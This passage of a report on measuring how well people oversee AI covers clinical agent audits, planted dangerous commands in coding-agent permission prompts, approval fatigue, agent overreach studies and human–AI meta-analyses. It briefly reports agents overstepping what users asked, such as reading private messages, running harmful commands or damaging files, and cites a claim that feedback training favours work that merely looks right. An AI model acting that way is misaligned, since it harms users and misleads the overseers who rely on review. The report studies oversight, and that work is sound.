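This procedure can reuse saved runs because the person steps in only after the agent has finished. If a person can correct the agent during a run, the correction changes what the agent does next, so evaluators have to run each policy for real or simulate it.

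### Sixteen agents audit patient records

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patient records. One of these questions was whether an intensive care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target was 76% reliability.

| System | Accuracy alone, first half | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Break-even review rate |
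|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| **GLM-5.2** | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the extra review to how well each agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4.

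GLM-5.2 didn't qualify even though its estimate was above the target. Its policy accepted 89% of the answers without review, so reviewers saw too few cases to make up the shortfall, however good they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct levels of confidence, and none of them worked as a cut-off, so it qualified only because a person would review every answer.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are less closely matched in accuracy than they appear. Their near-equal accuracies come from the half of the cases used to choose the policies. On the other half, the paper's breakdown by type of answer implies that Sonnet 5 was right 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 69%. Results at a single target are also noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right. Yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest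 usable cut-off happened to deliver far more reliability than the target required. The study shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs, but the exact gap in review between two agents means little.

The share of cases needing review also depends on how success is defined. In about 22% of all runs, the agent made a serious procedural error, sometimes while still getting the right answer. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share rose from 53% to 70%.

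### Nobody reviewed anything

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, and no clinician looked at any of the cases that the policies sent to a person. Sonnet 5's estimated reliability of 85.6% therefore combines 221 observed correct answers, out of 264 accepted, with about 100 assumed successes, out of 111 cases sent for review.

The study assumes that human review succeeds 90% of the time, and it presents every result as conditional on that assumption. Its lower bound allows for sampling error only in the accepted work. It also reports the break-even rate so that a hospital can compare it with its own reviewers. Lowering the assumed success rate to 80% raises the average share of cases needing review from 53% to 76%, and 311 of the 496 policies then send every case to a person. With the rate at 90%, no policy in the study could exceed 90% reliability,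 because the accepted work was always less accurate than the reviewers were assumed to be.

The published figures give a rough estimate of how many errors real reviewers would have to correct. Sonnet 5 was right on about 61 of the 111 cases that went to review. Reviewers who approved everything would succeed 55% of the time, below Sonnet 5's break-even rate of 67.7%. To reach that rate, they would have to correct about 15 of the 50 wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. To reach 90%, they would have to correct about 39. GPT-5.4 was right on about 82 of its 147 reviewed cases, so its reviewers would have more cases to check and would have to correct a larger share of the wrong answers, about 37 of 65, to break even.

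### The hardest cases go to the reviewer

Ninety per cent may be optimistic, because the policy sends people the cases the agent is least sure about. Sonnet 5 was wrong on 16% of its accepted answers and 45% of those sent for review. If cases that are hard for an agent are also hard for people, reviewers will do worse on them than on an ordinary sample.

The invented set of 100 cases shows how much this can matter. In the version described earlier, the AI gets all 50 easy cases right and is wrong on 20 of the 50 hard ones. The person alone is right on 45 of the easy cases and 25 of the hard ones, or 70% overall. A hospital that accepts the AI's easy answers and has the person redo the hard cases might use her 70% average to predict a reliability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. But she succeeds on only half of the hard cases, so the true figure is 75%, which is worse than the AI's 80% without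 any review. (Seeing the AI's answer could help her or mislead her further.)

Chatrath and colleagues hold the success rate of review constant in their calculations, but acknowledge that it may change with the review policy. A hospital that measures its reviewers' success rate under one cut-off therefore can't assume the same rate under another. Reviewing more cases will usually add easier ones, which should raise the success rate even if the reviewers don't improve.

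Selective review gives reviewers good reason to stay alert. People tend to miss errors when errors are rare, but nearly half of the answers sent for review were wrong. The drawback is that reviewers never see the answers the policy accepts, so they could not have caught about 43 of Sonnet 5's 93 wrong answers. A hospital that wants to know how many such errors it is letting through also has to check a random sample of accepted answers.

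Checking unflagged work can also make the result depend less on the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation of food assistance payments described earlier, included a scenario in which the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect. In that scenario, adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 17 to 25.

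Replacing the assumed 90% with evidence would take little work. If clinicians had reviewed Sonnet 5's 111 cases and got 100 right, the researchers could have counted 321 successes in 375 cases. The lower bound would have been about 82%, almost the same as the one in the table, and it would have been based on a real human–AI team's results. The study would need clinicians working under normal time pressure, and enough of them that the result didn't depend on one or two people.

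### Planting errors

Many kinds of agent work, such as code and long reports, have no answer key, so evaluators can plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch.

The largest recent test looked at permission prompts, where an agent asks a person to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that replaces most prompts.

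| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. But the testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If a hospital had a person review the commands that auto mode allowed, the 13.6% average would overstate how many of the remaining dangerous ones she would catch, as with the product rule.

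Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers at work.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Approval fatigue may not fully explain the drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

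*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher catch rate. In one condition, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People blocked 59.6% of these. They also allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, so the catch rate was not simply the result of refusing a lot of actions.

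The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is probably due more to differences between the tests than to differences between the people. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions were overreach, the session was short, and the screen described each action in plain language. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of bad actions that reviewers catch at work, where such actions are much rarer than in Yan's study and reviewers have more to lose than Anthropic's testers did.

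The score also depends on what counts as an error. Of Yan's 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would consider it helpful. Excluding that call raises the share of overreach that participants blocked to about 68%.

Yan had another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved most of the overreach they were asked about, so they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every action individually. The two groups' ratings of how much control they had did not reliably differ, so a survey of how in control reviewers feel would not have revealed this gap.

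Small errors are harder to catch than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A test that uses mostly blatant errors will therefore overestimate reviewers' reliability.

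Planted errors may also differ from the errors agents make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents are likely to make mistakes unlike those of people, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks right to human judges. If so, an error written by a researcher may be easier to spot than one made by an agent. Evaluators can reduce this problem by planting mistakes the agent has actually made, but they can only use those that someone has already found. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise while the agent works. To test that kind of supervision, evaluators need to plant errors in the agent's steps as well as in the final result.

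Evaluators also have to decide what counts as catching an error. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine learning researchers, some with the help of an AI auditing tool, look for errors in a paper written by an agent. They have an hour and must record where each error is and why it is wrong. Otherwise, a reviewer could get credit for a vague complaint that the results look suspicious.

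### How long review takes

A reviewer's catch rate means little unless the review time is also reported, since most reviewers would find more errors with more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with AI reviewers, which are easy to test in large numbers, by limiting how many figures they could look up. Each faulty draft contained one wrong figure. The reviewers caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

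Evaluators can use these results to calculate when thorough review is worthwhile. In the experiment, a lookup took three minutes and an error that got through lost ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time on average if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error. People would have a different curve, but evaluators could measure it in the same way by giving reviewers different amounts of time.

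Measuring time alone is much less informative. The people in Yan's study who approved every action took about eight seconds per decision, which could be plenty for a $12 insurance purchase but far too little for a complicated command. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI companies use software to track how much time their researchers spend reviewing AI output. They point out that the software wouldn't measure mental effort, because someone may spend fewer minutes on a task but concentrate harder.

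Faster review isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In an early study, people and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants, so a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected.

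### Approvals and interruptions

Companies can count approvals without running an experiment. According to Anthropic's announcement of auto mode, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many of them approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate can't show whether human review of an agent's commands is reliable. Two reviewers could each see 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and both approve 97%. One reads carefully and refuses nine of the dangerous commands and 21 safe ones. The other refuses 30 at random without reading any, and will probably catch none of the dangerous ones.

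The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This figure doesn't measure how well they catch errors, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind.

Approval rates also leave out people who have turned the prompts off, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports show how review can fail, but they don't measure how often it does.

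In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully. Some of them may be right, but a survey can't show which problems they would catch.

Interruptions are another possible sign of attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble.

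Closer supervision is a reasonable interpretation of a rising interruption rate, but the rise could also mean less patience. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the person already had enough help to continue alone. People who have used a tool 750 times also chose to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

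The most useful field data would show how much harm gets past review. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm.

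Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies record defects in AI-generated work, along with how much human review the work received, how severe each defect was and when someone found it. They warn that later checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI ones, so a low defect count could be falsely reassuring. Comparing levels of review has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison, since companies will probably give their riskiest work the closest review. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which outputs get closer review, then having experts look for defects in all the outputs without knowing which ones were chosen.

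## Can results be compared across studies?

A hospital that can't afford its own trial of pharmacists working with an AI may look at other people's trials instead. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. A meta-analysis can statistically combine their results into a single average, but how useful that average is to the hospital depends on how alike the experiments were.

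### The 2024 average

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues went through 5,126 papers and kept 74 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers reported 106 experiments, many of which had several conditions or measures of performance, so there were 370 comparisons in all. To put accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' g:

**g ≈ (team's average score − baseline's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores**

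The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread around their average. The full formula for g also includes a small correction for studies with few participants. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The baseline is the person alone when measuring augmentation, and the person or the AI, whichever performs better alone, when measuring synergy.

| Comparisons | Number | Synergy (95% interval) | Augmentation (95% interval) |
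|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| **AI better alone** | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| **Person better alone** | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| **Choosing an answer** | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| **Creating something** | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |

On average, human–AI teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Teams outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

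The overall synergy figure depends heavily on which tasks researchers studied. In about two thirds of the comparisons, the AI alone outperformed the human alone. If the two kinds of task had been evenly split, a simple average of their effects (−0.54 and 0.46) would have put synergy at about −0.04, close to zero.

The choice of statistical model also affects the results. When the person is the better member, synergy and augmentation are the same measure, yet the table gives 0.46 for one and 0.40 for the other. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 comparisons separately in a supplement and got 0.39 for both.

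For a hospital, the most important number is probably the heterogeneity. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy comes from something other than chance in sampling participants. That percentage doesn't show how much the experiments differ, but the supplement's variance estimate of 1.19 does, and it implies a standard deviation of about 1.1. If true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are positive. The interval from −0.39 to −0.07 is much narrower because it describes uncertainty about the average, which makes it a poor guide to what one hospital would find.

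Knowing whether the human or the AI is better does not narrow the range of results much. Vaccaro and colleagues found heterogeneity of 98.1% even among the 249 comparisons where the AI was better.

### Newer evidence

Those experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and few of them used generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues report that average synergy rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. They suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments that produce synergy.

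A successor to the meta-analysis appeared on 26 October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies of people working with generative AI, read them and extract the results. The agents found 420 eligible papers with 1,955 comparisons. Augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Almost none of the studies were in the 2024 set, so the results are good evidence that the overall pattern wasn't limited to older AI.

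The synergy figure is much less reliable than one would expect from 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 of them, from 54 experiments, included the AI's score alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results changed the figure from −0.35 to −0.20. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that experiments that test the AI alone may differ systematically from the rest. For example, if researchers mostly test the AI alone when they suspect that it is better, the average will be too low. Because only peer-reviewed papers qualified, many of the experiments probably used models that are now well behind the best.

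Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in their review of a single profession, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

### One gain, many effect sizes

Suppose an AI raises pharmacists' average score by five points. The standardized effect size, g, is 0.5 if the standard deviation of their scores is 10, but 0.25 if it is 20. The pharmacists catch the same number of extra errors in both cases, but the first gain would count as twice as large in a meta-analysis.

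The spread of scores depends partly on who takes part, since students and experts together have more varied scores than experts alone. It also depends on the length of the test, because luck affects scores more on a short test. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of five points, and an AI improves everyone by five points. If each answer is an independent draw, the same improvement produces very different standardized effect sizes on short and long tests.

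| Items per person | Standard deviation of scores | g for a five-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.2 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 9.4 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 5.4 | 0.93 |

Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments measured accuracy with as few as 15 images and others with as many as 500, and that their analysis doesn't account for this source of measurement error.

Using the AI as the baseline can distort g further. If everyone works through the same items, an AI with fixed answers gets the same score every time, so its standard deviation is zero. The usual formula pools the standard deviations of the two groups. Pooling a team's standard deviation of 10 with the AI's zero gives about 7, so if the team scores five points below the AI, g is −0.71. If the team scores five points below people working alone, whose scores also have a standard deviation of 10, g is −0.5. How much this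 affected the meta-analyses depends on how many of their studies reported the AI's score this way.

The same gain in percentage points can also mean different things. Raising accuracy from 70% to 72% removes one mistake in 15, while raising it from 97% to 99% removes two in three. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a scale that gives more credit for gains near 100%. That may help researchers, but a hospital would still want to know how many dangerous prescriptions went undetected.

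### Picking the better member

Researchers usually identify the better team member from the same noisy data they use to measure synergy, which tends to make the baseline too high.

Suppose a pharmacist and an AI are equally able, and each is right on 75% of cases in the long run. Each takes a test of 100 cases. By luck, the pharmacist gets 73 and the AI gets 78, so the researcher sets the baseline at 78. If the luck had gone the other way, the baseline would still have been 78. The higher of two equally good scores is above the true value on average, by about

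**Excess = 0.56 × standard error of one score**

The standard error, which is how far luck typically moves a score, is 4.3 points here. The baseline is therefore about 2.4 points too high on average, so a team that is also right 75% of the time will appear to have a synergy of about −2.4 points. With 25 cases the bias is about 4.9 points, and with 400 it is about 1.2.

The formula assumes that chance affects the two members' scores independently. If the pharmacist, the AI and the team all work through the same cases, the bias shrinks because an easy set raises all three scores. The bias also nearly disappears when one member is clearly better than the other. It would be about 0.1 points for a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, as in the invented set of 100 cases.

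The bias probably explains only part of the average synergy of −0.23. In an experiment with 50 people in each condition, chance differences between participants move a group's average by about 0.14 standard deviations. If two true averages are equal, picking the higher measured one would raise the baseline by at most about 0.08, though short tests could raise it more.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using one set of cases to decide which member is better and another to measure synergy. They can also report the team's advantage over each member separately, as Vaccaro and colleagues do in their supplement. The average advantage over the AI alone was 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62). On average, the teams clearly beat people and may have beaten the AI, but they did worse than whichever of the two was better in each experiment.

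### The same person in three trials

Ana, the invented person who readily adopts the AI's answers, shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Working alone, she is right on 75% of the cases the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. With the AI's help, she is right on 92.5% and 20%. Suppose three researchers each test her on a different set of cases, and the AI does badly on the first set, fairly well on the second and very well on the third. Suppose also that she responds to the AI in the same way each time.

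| AI's accuracy in the trial | Ana alone | Ana with the AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 62.5% | 56.3% | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| **80%** | 70.0% | 78.0% | +8.0 | −2.0 |
| **95%** | 73.8% | 88.9% | +15.1 | −6.1 |

One researcher would conclude that the AI harms Ana's work and another that it helps a great deal, although nothing about her has changed. The first trial is realistic, since Schemmer and colleagues' participants also saw an AI that was wrong about half the time. Synergy doesn't consistently rise or fall as the AI improves, because the better member changes from Ana to the AI.

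In practice, Ana would probably behave differently after noticing how often the AI was wrong. Her behaviour might also depend on her pay, her training and when she saw the advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis to record details like these. (Their paper is separate from the work on tiebreakers described earlier.)

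Participants saw the AI's output while deciding in 236 of the 370 comparisons Berger and colleagues examined, and gave their own answer first in 114. They earned more for doing well in 141 comparisons and had no incentive in 88. The papers didn't report incentives for the other 141. The middle half of the comparisons used between 15 and 100 trials per person, and all 370 came from laboratory or online experiments.

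The participants ranged from doctors to students to crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers gained less from generative AI than other people, but the 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant difference between these groups. It is therefore unclear how far results from one group apply to the other.

### Did anyone tell people whether they were right?

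Berger and colleagues were most interested in outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after they have decided. People who never find out when the AI was wrong have little chance of learning when to trust it. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and they accounted for 98 of the 370 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Number | Synergy (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
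| **All, without feedback** | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| **All, with feedback** | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| **Explanations, without feedback** | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| **Explanations, with feedback** | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When the AI explained its answers, synergy was positive with feedback and negative without it. The estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI deserves their trust. This could be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original meta-analysis, which averaged results with and without feedback.

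The positive estimate is uncertain, though. Its interval includes zero, and by the descriptions in the supplement, only four of the ten studies with feedback also had explanations. Berger and colleagues warn that their results are correlational, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks that suited teams better. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the analysis allowed for each of the other recorded characteristics in turn, but an unrecorded difference, or several differences acting together, could still explain it.

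Berger and colleagues found some more direct evidence of learning in three studies that had published individual decisions. Over time, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them useful signals about which answers to trust. An experiment that gave feedback to a random half of its participants would be a much better test.

The paper concludes that existing research underestimates the potential of human–AI collaboration. That may be right, but a team's potential can differ from its performance at work. In nearly all the comparisons that included feedback, participants received it after every trial. A pharmacist may never hear about a patient who was harmed, and a radiologist may learn of a missed cancer only years later. For jobs like these, the studies without feedback may be more realistic.

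### Could participants have known what to do?

A more basic problem is that many experiments don't give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision, according to *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025). Researchers often conclude that people relied on an AI too much or too little, but they can't support that conclusion if participants lacked this information.

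One of their examples is an imagined study in which people decide whether to book a flight after seeing an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight that the AI predicts will be late has an 80% chance of being late. If only one in ten is delayed, the chance is 31%. Someone who books a flight despite a predicted delay may be ignoring good advice or may sensibly assume that delays are rare, and the researchers can't tell which.

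Participants also need to know how the researchers will score them. Suppose a study pays pharmacists the same amount for every correct decision, but its analysis treats approving a dangerous prescription as ten times worse than holding back a safe one. A pharmacist who thinks a prescription has a 20% chance of being dangerous should approve it to earn the most money, but hold it back to get the best score in the analysis.

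An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, researchers could score people's decisions, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in some conditions, and four described their methods too vaguely to tell. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers.

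Some studies gave people information that was wrong for the cases they saw. Most often, researchers told people an AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then showed them another set on which its accuracy was different. The hotel-review and bird experiments by Cabrera and colleagues had this problem.

Hullman and colleagues defend giving participants a table of probabilities, even though doctors don't get one at work. They argue that real doctors have their own goals and beliefs, and that an experiment can't assume participants will bring the same ones into the laboratory. An experiment that does assume this partly tests whether participants happen to share the researchers' assumptions.

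This criticism weakens explanations of the results more than the results themselves. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can still show whether an AI raised people's accuracy. A finding that teams scored below the AI therefore still holds, but the claim that people's bias caused it may not. The missing information also makes studies harder to compare, because people who guess differently about the goal will probably have more varied scores, and a wider spread makes a standardised effect smaller.

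### Which studies belong together?

Before averaging results, a reviewer has to decide which studies are about the same kind of team. In the audit of 86 papers described at the start, Shi and colleagues found that titles and abstracts are a poor basis for this decision. They initially classed 74 of the papers as core studies of people working with AI (not the same 74 as in the meta-analysis). After reading the full texts, they removed 36 of these and added four that had looked marginal. Of the 36 they removed, 16 could help explain how teams work but gave no direct evidence, 12 were background or theory, and eight didn't make clear who was working with whom.

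Team vocabulary was a poor guide to whether a study examined a group or one person with an AI. It appeared in 20 of the 23 studies of groups, but also in 14 of the 27 studies of one person with an AI. A reviewer who searched for it would mix evidence about taking advice with evidence about how colleagues coordinate.

These counts come from a hand-picked set of papers and depend on debatable labels. Only 24 of the 86 papers had more than one coder. One pair of coders agreed on which arrangement a paper described in 9 of 16 cases, and another pair agreed in 7 of 15. A lead researcher then settled the final labels. Problems with the papers, the categories or both may explain why trained readers with the full text disagreed about half of the time.

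AI models can agree with one another and still be wrong, which is relevant to automated reviews such as *AutoAnalysis*. Shi and colleagues also asked two AI models to classify the 86 papers without the full texts, running each model twice. All four runs agreed on the arrangement for 59 papers, but 20 of those answers differed from the final human labels. The test was hard because the models had abstracts for only 40 of the papers.

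*AutoAnalysis* uses a more careful method, because its agents read the full text before including a paper. But its main check was a second AI model, which agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts. The second model also found no errors in the figures extracted from 30 papers. The researchers checked another 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, and they call for larger independent audits.

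Shi and colleagues propose that reviewers answer five questions before pooling studies:

- **Authority:** who can accept, reject or override the AI's output?
- **Expertise:** what does each person know?
- **Stability:** do people work together once or repeatedly?
- **Visibility:** who sees the AI's output and other people's responses to it?
- **Stakes:** what consequences did decisions have in the study?

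These questions would separate a study in which a pharmacist privately sees an AI's warning and can overrule it from one in which her manager also sees the warning. The questions are sensible, but nobody has shown that sorting studies this way makes their results more consistent. Researchers could test this by sorting the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis and checking how much of the 97.7% heterogeneity remains within each group. Many papers would be impossible to sort because few specify who could see the AI's output.

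### What studies would need to report

Most of these problems are much easier to fix when researchers publish a study than when someone tries to combine it with others years later.

| What to report | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| **Scores for the person, the AI and the team on the same cases, with standard deviations** | Calculate augmentation and synergy in points as well as in g |
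| **Separate results for cases the AI got right and wrong** | Estimate the result for an AI with a different accuracy |
| **Numbers of people and cases, and who saw which cases** | Judge how far luck affected the scores and the baseline |
| **How the researchers chose the cases** | Adjust the result for a different case mix |
| **Instructions, pay and feedback** | Check whether participants could have known the best decision |
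| **Who saw the AI's output and who could overrule it** | Decide which other studies belong in the same average |
| **Every individual decision, with names removed** | Study learning and redo the analysis |

Adding a score for the AI working alone would often take little effort. When the cases have known answers, researchers can run the AI on them in minutes, whereas finding participants can take months. Tasks such as writing reports take more effort, because someone has to judge the AI's work as well.

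Sharing individual decisions would help most, because other researchers could use them to work out much of the rest of the table. Berger and colleagues ask for this kind of data and found few public datasets that provide it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a central repository for data, code and records of how people used the AI. Hospitals may be unable to share scans or prescriptions, but they could often share whether each answer was right.

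Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to agree on standard tasks, payment schemes and measures. Standard tasks would make it easier to compare two AI systems or two interfaces, but they would be less useful to a hospital whose cases look nothing like the standard ones. Standard outcomes seem more useful for safety, and Wang and colleagues recommend that clinical trials use a common set of outcomes that prioritizes safety and errors.

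A hospital could learn much more from another hospital's trial if the trial reported results separately for prescriptions the AI got right and those it got wrong. If those results were like Ana's, a hospital whose own AI is right on 90% of prescriptions could expect its pharmacists to score about 0.9 × 92.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 85% with the AI and 73% without it. This estimate assumes that the pharmacists would respond to the AI as Ana did, but the hospital couldn't calculate even a rough figure from an average g of 0.64.

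## What turns measurements into a case that a team is safe to use?

A hospital that has run a trial, or used another hospital's results, still has to decide whether its own team is safe enough to use. The results come from the past and often from somewhere else, so the hospital needs an assurance case that explains why those results justify trusting this team next year.

The case starts with a claim, such as a limit on how often the team will fail. The context is the people, software version, interface and working conditions the claim covers. The evidence is trial results, logs and other records, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. A good case also lists the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. These may concern the claim itself, the quality of the evidence or the reasoning that connects them.

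In a report for the US Navy, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe assurance cases for AI as ad hoc. They also criticise the argument, which many such cases rely on, that a human supervisor will correct the AI's mistakes. They point out that supervisors are often ineffective because of confusing interfaces, dependence on the automation, too many alarms or skills that have faded from lack of practice.

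### A case for a hospital alerting tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI that monitors patients' vital signs and alerts a nurse when someone seems to be deteriorating. The nurse then decides whether to call a doctor. The hospital claims that over the next year, fewer than 10% of deteriorating patients on its adult wards will wait more than 30 minutes for a doctor. The claim applies to version 3 of the tool, with alerts sent to nurses' phones and the hospital's usual day and night staffing.

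An invented first draft of the argument might look like this.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Does the evidence support the step? |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool notices deteriorating patients** | It alerted for 90% of them in the developer's test | Partly, if the hospital's patients are similar. AI accuracy says nothing about what nurses do next |
| **Nurses notice and understand the alerts** | They gave the app 85 out of 100 for usability | No. A nurse can like an app and still overlook an alert |
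| **Nurses act on the alerts in time** | All of them completed the training | No. They may know what to do but not do it at 4 a.m. after a run of false alarms |
| **Nurses catch patients the tool misses** | They caught 70% of deteriorating patients before the tool arrived | No. They may check a patient less often when the tool is silent |
| **Fewer than 10% of patients wait too long** | In a 15-week trial on the wards, 18 of 300 did | Yes, for wards and shifts like those in the trial |

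Without the trial, the hospital would have no case that the team is safe. The tool's accuracy, the usability score, the training record and the nurses' earlier performance could all be exactly as the table describes even if nurses acted in time on 70% of alerts and noticed 30% of the patients the tool missed. In that case, 34% of patients would wait too long.

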